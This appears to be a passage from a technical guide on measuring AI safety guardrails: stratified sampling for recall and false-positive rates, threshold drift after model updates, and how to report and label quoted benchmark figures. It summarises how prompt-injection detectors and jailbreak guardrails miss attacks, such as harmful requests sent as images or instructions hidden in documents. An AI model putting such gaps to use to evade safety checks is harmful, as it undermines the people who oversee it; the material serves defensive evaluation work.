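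### Why reviewing only flagged prompts cannot give recall

Many teams already review flagged prompts, and those reviews can be used to estimate precision but not recall. Suppose a guardrail screens 100,000 prompts and flags 1,000. Reviewers label a random 200 of the flagged prompts and find 120 harmful. Precision is about 60%, so about 600 of the flagged prompts are harmful and about 400 are benign.

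Recall also depends on how many of the 99,000 prompts that the guardrail let through were harmful. Recall is 100% if none were, but only 38% if 1% were, because the guardrail then missed 990 harmful prompts. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged prompts instead of 200 wouldn't reveal how many it missed. Neither would complaints, since users whose harmful requests succeed have no reason to complain.

The reviews do give a good estimate of FPR if harmful prompts are rare. With 400 false alarms, FPR is 0.40% if all the prompts let through are benign, and 0.42% if 5% of them are harmful.

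### Estimating recall from a sample of both groups

To estimate recall, the team must also label some of the prompts the guardrail let through. Suppose they label 2,000 of these and find 4 harmful ones.

| | All prompts | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful | Estimated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 | 400 |
| Let through | 99,000 | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) | 198 | 98,802 |

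Recall is then 600 / 798, or 75%, and FPR is 400 / 99,202, or 0.4%. This is a stratified estimate, in which the team samples each group separately and scales the results up to the group's full size. Each labelled prompt from the flagged group represents 5 prompts, and each from the other group represents 49.5. Adding up the labels without these weights would greatly overstate both rates, giving a recall of 97% (120 of 124) and an FPR of 3.9% (80 of 2,076).

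The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on only four misses. The Wilson interval for 4 misses in 2,000 is 0.08% to 0.51%, or 77 to 508 misses in all the traffic. This alone puts recall between about 54% and 89%. FPR is much more certain, as the interval for precision is 53% to 67%, which puts FPR between about 0.34% and 0.47%.

The recall estimate depends heavily on the labels given to those few misses. If annotators found a fifth harmful prompt, it would fall from 75% to 71%. If two of the four were actually benign, it would rise to 86%. A labelling error on only 1 in 1,000 of the prompts let through would be enough, so a second person should check every apparent miss and some of the prompts labelled benign.

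Even if the sample of 2,000 had contained no misses, the upper limit would be 190 misses in the traffic, which puts the lower limit on recall at 76%. Labelling 20,000 prompts and finding 40 misses would narrow the original interval to between 69% and 80%, but would take ten times as much labelling.

### Looking harder where misses are likely

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold reduces the uncertainty with less work, because a guardrail that ranks prompts well will have many of its misses there. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 3,000 of the prompts it let through scored between 0.1 and 0.5. If these contain 150 of the 198 misses, 5% of them are harmful, compared with 0.05% of the other 96,000.

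The team could then label 500 prompts from the higher-scoring group and 1,500 from the rest, and scale up each group's results separately. This would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 99 to about 63 without extra labelling. Labelling only the prompts near the threshold would be a mistake, because the team could not then estimate how many misses had very low scores.

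The team can also look for unfamiliar prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this for its own guardrail. The system measures the distance in meaning between each conversation and the ten most similar training texts. It keeps conversations whose distance is greater than 99% of the distances between training texts, and groups similar ones together. When a group contains at least 30 conversations, staff check whether it represents a new category of harm.

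A search like this can find misses that a random sample would probably not include. But it selects unusual prompts by design, so their miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. The team can include these prompts in the recall estimate only as a separate group with its own weight.

### What a flag rate on unlabelled traffic shows

The share of all traffic that a guardrail flags requires no labels. With base rate p, recall R and false-positive rate F,

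flag rate = pR + (1 − p)F

Since pR can't be negative, F is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − p. If harmful prompts are rare, FPR therefore can't be much higher than the flag rate. In the example, the flag rate is 1% and the base rate is 0.8%, so FPR can't exceed 1.01%. The FPR measured from the labels was 0.4%.

A high flag rate also implies a minimum FPR. If a guardrail flags 44% of traffic and 1% of prompts are harmful, its FPR must be at least 43%, even if it catches every harmful prompt.

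The flag rate gives little information about recall. It sets a useful upper limit on recall only if harmful prompts are more common than flags. For instance, if 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a guardrail that flags 0.05% of traffic can catch at most half of the harmful prompts.

A flag rate can also be low because the guardrail can't process some of the traffic. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested two text-only guardrails on requests that arrived as images. Each let through all 100 harmful requests, all 100 hard benign ones and all 100 ordinary benign ones. Both guardrails did separate harmful from benign requests when the requests arrived as text. A team should therefore send a few known harmful examples through every input channel before treating a low flag rate as a good result.

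### The published rates of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published several rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails that mainly target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first three rates below come from Sharma and colleagues, and the fourth from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

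| System | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version, same range of weapons | About 1.74% | "False-positive rate" on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | Increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, compared with the same model without the classifiers |
| Production version of 2026 | 0.05% | Share of queries refused in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |

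The 0.38% is the increase in refusals, not a labelled FPR. Some of the additional refusals may have been correct, in which case the share of benign conversations newly refused would be slightly lower. The classifiers' own FPR could be higher, because the figure leaves out any benign conversations that they flagged but the main model would have refused anyway. The increase amounts to 19 conversations, which gives a sampling interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.59%.

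The 0.05% is the flag rate of the whole system, so the FPR is at most about 0.05% if few queries are harmful. The first stage, a probe that reads the main model's activations, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which cleared most of it. Anyone who quotes a flag rate for a system like this should say which stage it describes.

The 0.05% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as substantially lower. The 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% is an increase per conversation. If queries were flagged independently at a rate of 0.05%, about 0.38% of conversations with seven or eight queries would contain a flag. The two systems also enforced different policies and guarded different models.

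The paper's own comparison of four systems suggests a smaller improvement. The refusal rate on production traffic was 0.073% for a last-generation system and 0.050% for the new one, a reduction of about a third. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. The new system's clearer advantage is that it uses about an eighth as much compute as the more efficient intermediate design.

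These rates also show why local measurement is necessary. The team had set the thresholds of the last-generation system and one intermediate design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. The WildChat rate overestimated both production rates, by different amounts.

An average false-positive rate over all traffic can also hide a higher rate for one group of users. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry-related queries. A university chemistry department would need a sample of its own prompts to find out how often the classifiers would interrupt its work.

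Recall and flag rate must be measured on the same version of a guardrail. The best-known result in the 2025 paper is that no participant found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, but the prototype they tested refused about 44% of traffic. The 0.38% increase comes from a different version, which refused more than 95% of a separate set of automated jailbreak attempts.

### What a model update can do to a fixed threshold

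Even a carefully measured FPR can become wrong as soon as the underlying language model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that classify prompts using the language model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one version of the model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then switched to an updated version of the model and left the probe and threshold unchanged.

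The main results cover 18 tests of 16 public model updates, two of which were tested on two datasets. Each test used five training runs and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for measuring FPR. Shire and Kim say a guardrail "fails closed" if its FPR at least doubles and "fails open" if its FPR falls by at least half.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
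|---|---|---|
| Updates | Mostly from a base model to a version tuned to follow instructions | New releases of instruction-tuned models, and successive stages of training |
| Failed closed | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Failed open | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Smaller change in FPR | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

FPR rose most when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, so anyone who checked only recall would have thought the guardrail had improved. In the one case that failed open, recall fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

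AUROC did not reflect these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is set so that 1% of them reach it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of benign prompts will reach the threshold, but AUROC will stay the same. In the experiment, changes in the average and spread of the benign scores explained most of the change in FPR.

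The Phase 1 results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary update, since few teams deploy a base model and later replace it with an instruction-tuned one. Phase 2 is closer to normal practice, but its counts are less certain. In both cases that failed closed, the update also changed the format in which the model received the prompt. When Shire and Kim read the activations at a different position in the text, no Phase 2 case failed closed, but two updates that had not previously failed open did so. They conclude that they can't attribute the difference between the phases to the type of update alone. The models were also fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

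Guardrails that read only the user's text don't depend on the main model's activations, so replacing that model can't change their scores on the same prompts. Anthropic's production system, however, includes a probe that does depend on those activations. Updating any guardrail's own weights can also move its scores relative to the threshold.

### Re-setting the threshold after an update

Shire and Kim also tested a repair that needed no new labels. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine Phase 1 tests, this returned the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

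The repair restores FPR but not necessarily recall. After the Mistral update, recall at the new threshold was 35% on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. The stored prompts must also come from the same population as the original ones, and the team must protect them from tampering.

A team can detect a problem by counting how many of the stored benign prompts reach the old threshold. Across the Phase 1 updates and many layers of the models, this count detected 94% of the cases in which FPR had doubled or halved, and gave no false alarm in 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected only 2% of the doubled or halved cases. The count can still mislead by chance, because at an FPR of 1%, only about 10 of 1,000 prompts should reach the threshold.

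A team that kept its labelled local sample and the weights can also re-estimate recall without new labels. Suppose an updated guardrail catches 110 of the 120 harmful prompts from the flagged group and 2 of the 4 from the other group. Weighted recall is 649 / 798, or 81%. The unweighted figure of 112 / 124, or 90%, would exaggerate the improvement. The new estimate is valid only if the developers didn't use the sample to train or choose the updated version.

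### A fixed threshold on new kinds of text

The traffic can change even if the software doesn't. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) chose thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of 399 ordinary benign prompts. He then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of text. The table gives recall followed by FPR.

| Text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
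|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, used to set the threshold | 45% / 1.0% | 47% / 1.0% | 16% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 86% / 1.3% | 99% / 16.6% | 92% / 19.6% |
| Documents with hidden scams or misinformation | 35% / 39.7% | 78% / 14.5% | 10% / 2.7% |
| Documents with hidden instructions to change the output | 31% / 39.7% | 31% / 14.5% | 3% / 2.7% |
| Benign prompts with words typical of attacks | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

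Both error rates changed because the benign text changed along with the attacks. If a team validated ProtectAI v2 on typed prompts and later let users upload documents, the guardrail's false-positive rate could rise from 1% to about 40% while its recall fell.

Resetting the threshold would help in only some of these cases. On documents with hidden instructions to change the output, ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, which means that attacks usually scored lower than benign documents. No threshold can fix that, and sampling just below the threshold wouldn't find misses efficiently. Biswas also tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. On the same documents, it had an AUROC of 0.91 but missed 81% of the attacks, with an FPR of only 0.1%.

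Biswas attributes the judge's misses entirely to the threshold. A lower threshold would probably catch more attacks, since the judge's FPR was well below the 1% target. But an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show how many attacks the judge would catch at an FPR of 1%, so its ranking may also cause some of the misses.

Sangfor's deployed guardrail had similar failures. Ming and colleagues built test sets from live traffic around threats that had got past it. The version deployed in March 2026 caught 43% of requests to help with gambling, with an FPR of 18%. On requests framed as role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the benign ones. After updates for each threat, recall was about 98% or higher and FPR was below 2% on both sets.

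These are the company's own results on threats it selected, so they don't measure the guardrail's recall on all traffic. But they show how quickly a validation can become incomplete, because between April and June 2026 staff identified 15 new threats that the guardrail had to learn to handle.

Sangfor's system releases an update only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. This limits the damage an update can do to existing detection, but each update is compared only with the previous version, so small losses could add up over several updates. The check also covers only the threats already on the list. The update for gambling lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 77.8% to 73.8%.

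### Alarms that need no labels

A team can monitor the guardrail's scores continuously and label a new sample when the scores change suddenly. Leong compared recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With a window of 100 scores, this method detected 87% of the changes he introduced, after about 40 inputs on average.

Leong's test was easier than real monitoring, because he mostly replaced benign prompts with harmful ones. He notes that it measures whether the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms were also 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic unless he recalibrated the alarm on representative data. Shire and Kim found a similar weakness in a related test, which detected 97% of harmful changes in FPR but raised an alarm in almost half of the cases without a harmful change.

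### Changes that should trigger revalidation

If the old labelled sample still represents the traffic and the policy, the team can run the new software on the same prompts. Otherwise, the team needs new prompts or new labels.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New version of the guardrail, or of a main model whose activations it reads | Rescore the stored sample, and re-set the threshold if FPR has moved |
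| New threshold, mode, token limit, prompt template or serving software | Rescore the stored sample through the production system |
| Hosted guardrail that the provider can change without notice | Rescore the stored sample on a fixed schedule |
| New main model behind a guardrail that screens responses | Label a sample of the new model's responses |
| New language, customer group, product or type of input | Draw and label a new sample |
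| New type of attack or category of harm | Collect examples and measure recall, and measure FPR on benign prompts of the same type |
| New policy | Relabel the stored sample and recalculate the figures |
| Unexplained change in the flag rate or scores | Label a recent sample before changing the threshold |

Traffic can also drift without an event to prompt a new test. A team could label 20 flagged prompts and 200 others each week, and after ten weeks it would have a sample as large as the one in the example. One week's labels would contain too few misses to estimate recall, but two or three misses of the same kind in a week would be a good reason to investigate immediately.

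## What should a report state, and how should it mark quoted figures?

A team that retests a guardrail soon has several figures for it, including the vendor's published score, its own first result and the result after the latest update. If they all go in one spreadsheet column headed "recall", nobody can tell them apart later, so whoever writes down a figure has to record its source too. Two software projects have built formats for recording sources, and older rules from medicine, standardization and hardware testing show what else a report should contain.

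### The any-guardrail registry

Mozilla.ai's tool for running guardrails, any-guardrail, includes a registry of benchmark scores. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, contributors tag each score they add as "published" and give the web address of the source, or as "measured" and give the version of the harness that produced it.

Each score is also stored with a record of mozilla.ai's five conditions for a comparison, from dataset revision to harness, and the software compares two scores only if these records match. For a published score, the harness field contains the word "published" instead of a harness version, so the score can't appear in the same column as a measured one. A missing score appears as a dash, never as 0.

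The documentation's example is a published F1 of 0.91 for a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset, on deepset's own dataset. The entry gives the address of the model card, the test split, "injection" as the positive class and a threshold of 0.5. It also has a contamination flag, because deepset trained the detector on this dataset.

However, the example's harness field reads "published:model-card" without naming the model card. If another company published a score for the same split, metric and threshold, a contributor could enter the same harness value. The software would then place the two scores side by side, even though the companies had used different harnesses. Naming the model card in the field would prevent this.

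The registry's page on Meta's injection detector, *Prompt Guard 2*, lists three scores:

| Dataset | Metric | Value |
|---|---|---|
| deepset's injection dataset | F1 | 0.235294 |
| NotInject | FPR | 0.0315789 |
| Gandalf, a set of attacks | Recall | 0.973214 |

All three scores are tagged "measured" and have the same harness version, so a reader knows that nobody copied them from Meta. The threshold policy is "native-valid", which apparently means the harness used the guardrail's own verdict. Because the datasets and metrics differ, the registry compares each score only with other guardrails' scores on the same dataset.

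The F1 of 0.235 shows that Prompt Guard 2 doesn't generally catch 97% of attacks with an FPR of 3%, though a reader who saw only the last two rows might conclude that it does. If half of the prompts in deepset's dataset were attacks, that F1 would mean a recall between 13% and 27%, depending on the number of false alarms.

The entry omits the date, the number of items and which of the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 mozilla.ai tested, all of which a reader needs. It also lists the dataset revision as "unspecified" in all three rows. A reader can work out some of the counts from the decimals. The recall of 0.973214 equals 109 of 112, and the FPR of 0.0315789 equals 3 of 95 or 6 of 190. The 95% interval for the FPR would be 1.1% to 8.9% with 95 prompts and 1.5% to 6.7% with 190.

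On the registry's *WildGuard* page, a warning sign in the contamination column marks the F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix, the dataset on which Ai2 trained the guardrail. The column is blank for the other five scores, which could mean that someone checked for overlap and found none, or that nobody checked. The page also lists an FPR of 1.2% on XSTest and 78.9% on OR-Bench, so a vendor who quoted only the XSTest figure would badly mislead buyers with difficult benign traffic.

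### The Every Eval Ever schema

The tag "published" doesn't show whether the vendor or an outsider ran the test. Every Eval Ever, the format and public repository that Batzner and colleagues built for AI evaluation results of all kinds, has separate fields for where a result came from and who ran the evaluation. The first records whether the result came from a document, such as a paper or leaderboard, or from an evaluation run. The second records the evaluator: the model's developer ("first party"), an independent party ("third party") or the person contributing the record ("self").

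Figures from earlier sections would fit the format as follows:

| Figure | Where the contributor got it | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ToxicChat F1 for gpt-oss-safeguard | Document | First party |
| Llama Guard 3's ToxicChat F1 in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro paper | Document | Third party |
| A bank's test of a guardrail on its own traffic | Evaluation run | Self |

When a vendor contributes the log of its own test, its figures fit both "first party" and "self". The vendor should mark them "first party" so that readers know it has an interest in the result.

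Copied scores are a bigger problem. A contributor who took WildGuard's ToxicChat score from *GuardReasoner*, which probably copied it, would record an independent test that never happened. Contributors should therefore cite the paper that first reported a score.

The format also marks a setting as missing if the contributor doesn't know it, instead of filling in a default. Each metric has a note on whether higher or lower is better, which would prevent confusion between the two opposite meanings of ASR in work on guardrails. When two sources disagree about a score, the repository keeps both records. Contributors correct errors through a separate notice rather than overwriting the old entry.

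Contributors can also attach the model's answer to each test item. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared individual answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. The total scores would have shown only that the results differed. This is another reason to release item identifiers with guardrail results.

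### Rules from medicine, standardization and hardware testing

Medical researchers have had a reporting checklist for diagnostic tests since 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) updated it to 30 items in *STARD 2015*. They note that a test's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus FPR) vary with the patients and the setting. Researchers should therefore report where, when and how they found their patients.

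Several other items on the list apply directly to guardrails. Researchers should give the cut-off for a positive result, explain why they chose it, and say whether they chose it in advance. They should report whether the people who established the diagnosis knew the test result, and how they handled unclear results in the analysis. They should also include a table of test results against true diagnoses, which for a guardrail is the table of four counts, and name their sources of funding.

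ISO/IEC TS 4213 is an international specification for testing classifiers of any kind. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published it in 2022 and confirmed it in 2025, but has marked it for revision. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) reproduces the specification's text unchanged.

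The specification requires testers to use the same test data for all the models they compare, so a score copied from a test on other data can't be part of a comparison. It also requires them to exclude items that overlap with training data. Outsiders can rarely show that a test meets this requirement, because most training data are private.

The specification recommends that testers describe the source, size and composition of the training and test data, how they established the correct labels, how reliable those labels are, and which hardware and software they used. It also recommends that they state whether they tested differences for statistical significance. A report should describe any such test as well as name it, because the name can be wrong. For example, the specification's section on the "Bonferroni correction" describes Holm's method.

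MLCommons, an industry association, runs the MLPerf benchmarks, which mainly measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It reviews results that members submit, but companies can also run the benchmarks on their own. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require these companies to write "unverified" next to every score and add that MLCommons hasn't verified the result. The main text, table or figure must name the organization, the benchmark version and the system. A footnote must give further details, including the source of the score and the date the writer retrieved it.

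The guidelines also allow companies to compare MLPerf scores only with other MLPerf scores, and only between versions that MLCommons considers compatible. If one score is verified and the other isn't, the company must add a warning that the unverified test may not have followed the rules. An average of several MLPerf scores never counts as an official result, even if every score in it is official.

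| | STARD 2015 | TS 4213 | MLPerf guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Setting, dates and selection of patients | Source, size and composition | Benchmark name and version |
| Results | Table of results against diagnoses | Correct and incorrect classifications at representative operating points | The benchmark's main score |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or similar | Significance tests, or a statement that there were none | No rule |
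| Who is responsible | Funders and their role | No rule | Submitting organization, and whether MLCommons verified the score |
| Quoted figures | No rule | No rule | Source and date of retrieval |

Of the three, the medical list is the most useful for describing a test, and only the MLPerf guidelines cover the reuse of a score. Neither is enough for guardrails, because readers need to understand the test and know who ran it.

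The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are stricter and prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results for AILuminate, MLCommons' suite of safety benchmarks. This protects readers from careless tests, but a similar rule for guardrails would also stop independent testers from reporting that a product does worse than its vendor claims. Labelling each result clearly is better for guardrails, especially since no organization has the authority to verify every result.

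### A minimum guardrail report

The rules and registries above, together with the errors described in earlier sections, suggest eight items that every report should include.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The four counts for each dataset, including how unusable answers were scored | They can calculate recall, FPR, precision and F1 themselves, and adjust precision to their own base rate |
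| Dataset, revision and split | Two revisions can differ in both prompts and labels |
| Label mapping, including the positive class and any middle category | Counting "controversial" as harmful can multiply the FPR |
| Guardrail version, size, mode, policy, prompt template and harness | Each of these can change the verdicts |
| Threshold, and how and on which data the tester chose it | A threshold that the tester fitted to the test items flatters the guardrail |
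| 95% intervals for recall and FPR, and whether any items are variants of one another | A small or repetitive test set makes a rate much less certain than it looks |
| Contamination: overlap found, none found, or unknown | A high score may reflect familiar prompts |
| Who ran the test, when, and any financial tie to the vendor | Hosted guardrails change over time, and vendors gain from good results |

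The contamination entry should never be blank, because readers tend to take a blank as good news.

Some claims need more than this minimum. A claim that one guardrail beats another needs a head-to-head comparison and a paired test, and a prediction of error rates in deployment needs a labelled sample of traffic from that deployment.

### Repairing a table that mixes quoted and measured scores

Suppose a company sells a guardrail called Larch and compares it with three rivals on a public dataset called DemoChat. All the names and figures in this example are invented. The first draft of the company's paper contains this table:

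| Guardrail | F1 on DemoChat |
|---|---|
| Larch (ours) | **84.6** |
| Rowan | 82.0 |
| Alder | 78.8 |
| Hazel | 0 |

Below the table, the company claims that Larch beats the best existing guardrail by 2.6 points. But the company ran only Larch and Alder. It copied Rowan's score from a model card and entered 0 for Hazel because Hazel's licence forbids testing. That zero lowers the rivals' average from 80.4 to 53.6.

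Rowan's score also comes from different data. The company tested Larch on revision 2 of DemoChat, where 400 of 2,000 prompts are harmful. Rowan's developer used revision 1, where 300 of 3,000 are harmful, and reported 84.0% recall along with the F1. These figures imply an FPR of about 2.3%. If Rowan had the same recall and FPR on a set with revision 2's share of harmful prompts, its F1 would be about 87%, which is higher than Larch's.

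That recalculated score doesn't belong in the table either, because nobody knows whether Rowan's error rates would stay the same on the new prompts. Rowan's developer also used the threshold with the highest F1, which favours Rowan. The report should list the figures the company measured separately from those it quoted.

The first table contains only the company's own results. Its caption reads: "We ran these tests on 14 September 2026 on the test split of DemoChat revision 2 (400 harmful and 1,600 benign prompts), with default thresholds. Brackets show 95% Wilson intervals. A dash means that we did not run the guardrail."

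| Guardrail | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 (8B) | 312, or 78.0% (73.7% to 81.8%) | 80, or 5.0% (4.0% to 6.2%) | 78.8% |
| Hazel 3 | — | — | — |
| Larch 1.3 (ours) | 340, or 85.0% (81.2% to 88.2%) | 64, or 4.0% (3.1% to 5.1%) | 84.6% |
| Rowan (4B) | — | — | — |

The second table has the caption "Other parties published these figures. We have not checked them, and they are not comparable with our results or with each other."

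| Guardrail | Quoted figure | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel 3 | Recall 91% | Developer's own attacks, number and FPR not stated | Developer's product page, undated, read on 10 September 2026 |
| Rowan (4B) | F1 82.0%, recall 84.0% | DemoChat revision 1, 300 harmful prompts of 3,000, threshold with the highest F1 | Developer's model card of 3 March 2026, read on 10 September 2026 |

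The guardrails are in alphabetical order, and no score is in bold. The company should not rank all four or subtract a figure in one table from one in the other. Hazel's recall of 91%, for example, is the highest of the four, but its developer may have used easier attacks or accepted far more false alarms.

In the first table, the company can compare Larch with Alder because both guardrails judged the same prompts. Suppose Larch alone caught 52 harmful prompts and Alder alone caught 24. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.001, so the paper can claim that Larch has higher recall on this kind of prompt. Suppose also that Larch alone flagged 30 benign prompts and Alder alone flagged 46. The p-value is then 0.07, so the paper shouldn't claim that Larch raises fewer false alarms.

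If a publisher or a slide has room for only one table, the company should write "quoted" next to each copied score, as MLCommons requires "unverified" next to each score it hasn't reviewed. A symbol or a grey background is easier to lose than a word when someone copies the numbers into another document. Even with these labels, the company shouldn't rank the scores or bold the highest one.

MLCommons allows companies to compare verified with unverified scores if they add a warning. That is reasonable for MLPerf, because both scores come from the same benchmark with published rules. Quoted guardrail figures usually lack common rules, so a warning wouldn't make it meaningful to subtract one figure from another.

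### Wording for an abstract and a product page

Many people read only the abstract, so it should make the origin of each number clear without the tables. For Larch, it could say:

> "On 2,000 prompts from DemoChat revision 2 (400 of them harmful), Larch 1.3 had a recall of 85.0% (95% interval 81.2% to 88.2%) and an FPR of 4.0% (3.1% to 5.1%) at its default threshold. Alder 2, which we ran on the same prompts, had a recall of 78.0% and an FPR of 5.0%. We did not run Rowan."

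The abstract doesn't need Rowan's published F1. If the company wants to include the figure, it should name the developer as the source and say that the data were different: "Rowan's developer reports an F1 of 82.0% on an earlier revision of the dataset."

A product page has less space and less expert readers, for whom counts are easier to understand than technical terms:

> "In our September 2026 test, Larch 1.3 flagged 340 of 400 harmful prompts and 64 of 1,600 harmless ones. The prompts came from a public dataset. No outside organization has checked this result, and the rates may differ on your traffic."

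The page should not say "Larch blocks 85% of attacks", because that generalizes a result on 400 prompts to all attacks and leaves out the false alarms. The page should also leave out Larch's precision, which was 84% in the test but would be about 2% if 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful.

A customer who repeats the vendor's figure in an internal document should keep the attribution: "The vendor reports that Larch flagged 85% of harmful prompts in its own test in September 2026. We have not tested it on our users' prompts." After a local test, the customer can replace both sentences with its own result. Until then, it should avoid the word "validated", because readers may take it to mean that someone tested the guardrail for their setting.

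### Do long checklists go unused?

Critics of reporting rules usually object that people ignore them, and evidence from medicine partly supports this. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found studies reported, on average, only 1.4 more items after the first STARD list appeared (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). Two dozen journals had published the list, so a lack of publicity doesn't explain the small gain.

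*Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound. On average, the studies reported 19.7 of the 30 items on the STARD list, and only five cited the list as a guide. Nearly all reported the first seven items, which cover the title, abstract, background, aims and choice of patients, so the average for the other 23 was only about 56%. Most researchers would probably have included the first seven without a list, so the 19.7 average makes the list look more effective than it was.

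Reuel and colleagues, who audited public AI evaluation results, argue that forms evaluators must fill in by hand create extra work and have not been widely used. Their solution is to make every field optional and have software collect what has already been published. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records for the same reason.

A reporting list with optional fields is easier to adopt than a compulsory one and brings in many more records, but it doesn't make people report what they would otherwise leave out. In the Every Eval Ever repository, every record includes the model's name, but on average across the 31 formats, only 30% include the number of test items and 23% the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

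Compulsory fields don't solve the problem either if people can fill them with placeholders. The any-guardrail registry has a field for the dataset revision, but its value is "unspecified" in the entries for Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. The software could give contributors a reason to state the revision by treating "unspecified" as different from every other value, including another "unspecified". A score without a revision would then never appear in a comparison.

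MLCommons can enforce its guidelines more strongly because it owns the MLPerf trademark. A company that breaks the guidelines must take down the material within three business days of a report from MLCommons, and may lose the right to submit results. Nobody has comparable power over guardrail vendors, but large buyers can refuse to consider a score that comes without its four counts.

The objection is therefore much weaker against the eight items in the minimum report than against a list of 30. A harness already holds most of the information, including the counts, dataset revision, guardrail version and settings, threshold and date. It can also calculate the intervals and print everything next to the score. The tester then has to explain only the label mapping, the choice of threshold, any known overlap with training data and any tie to the vendor, which takes about four sentences.

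If even that is too much, as on a slide, the tester should keep the four counts, the dataset revision, the guardrail's version and threshold, and the name of whoever ran the test. Readers can calculate the rates and approximate intervals from the counts, but they can't work out the other details from the score.
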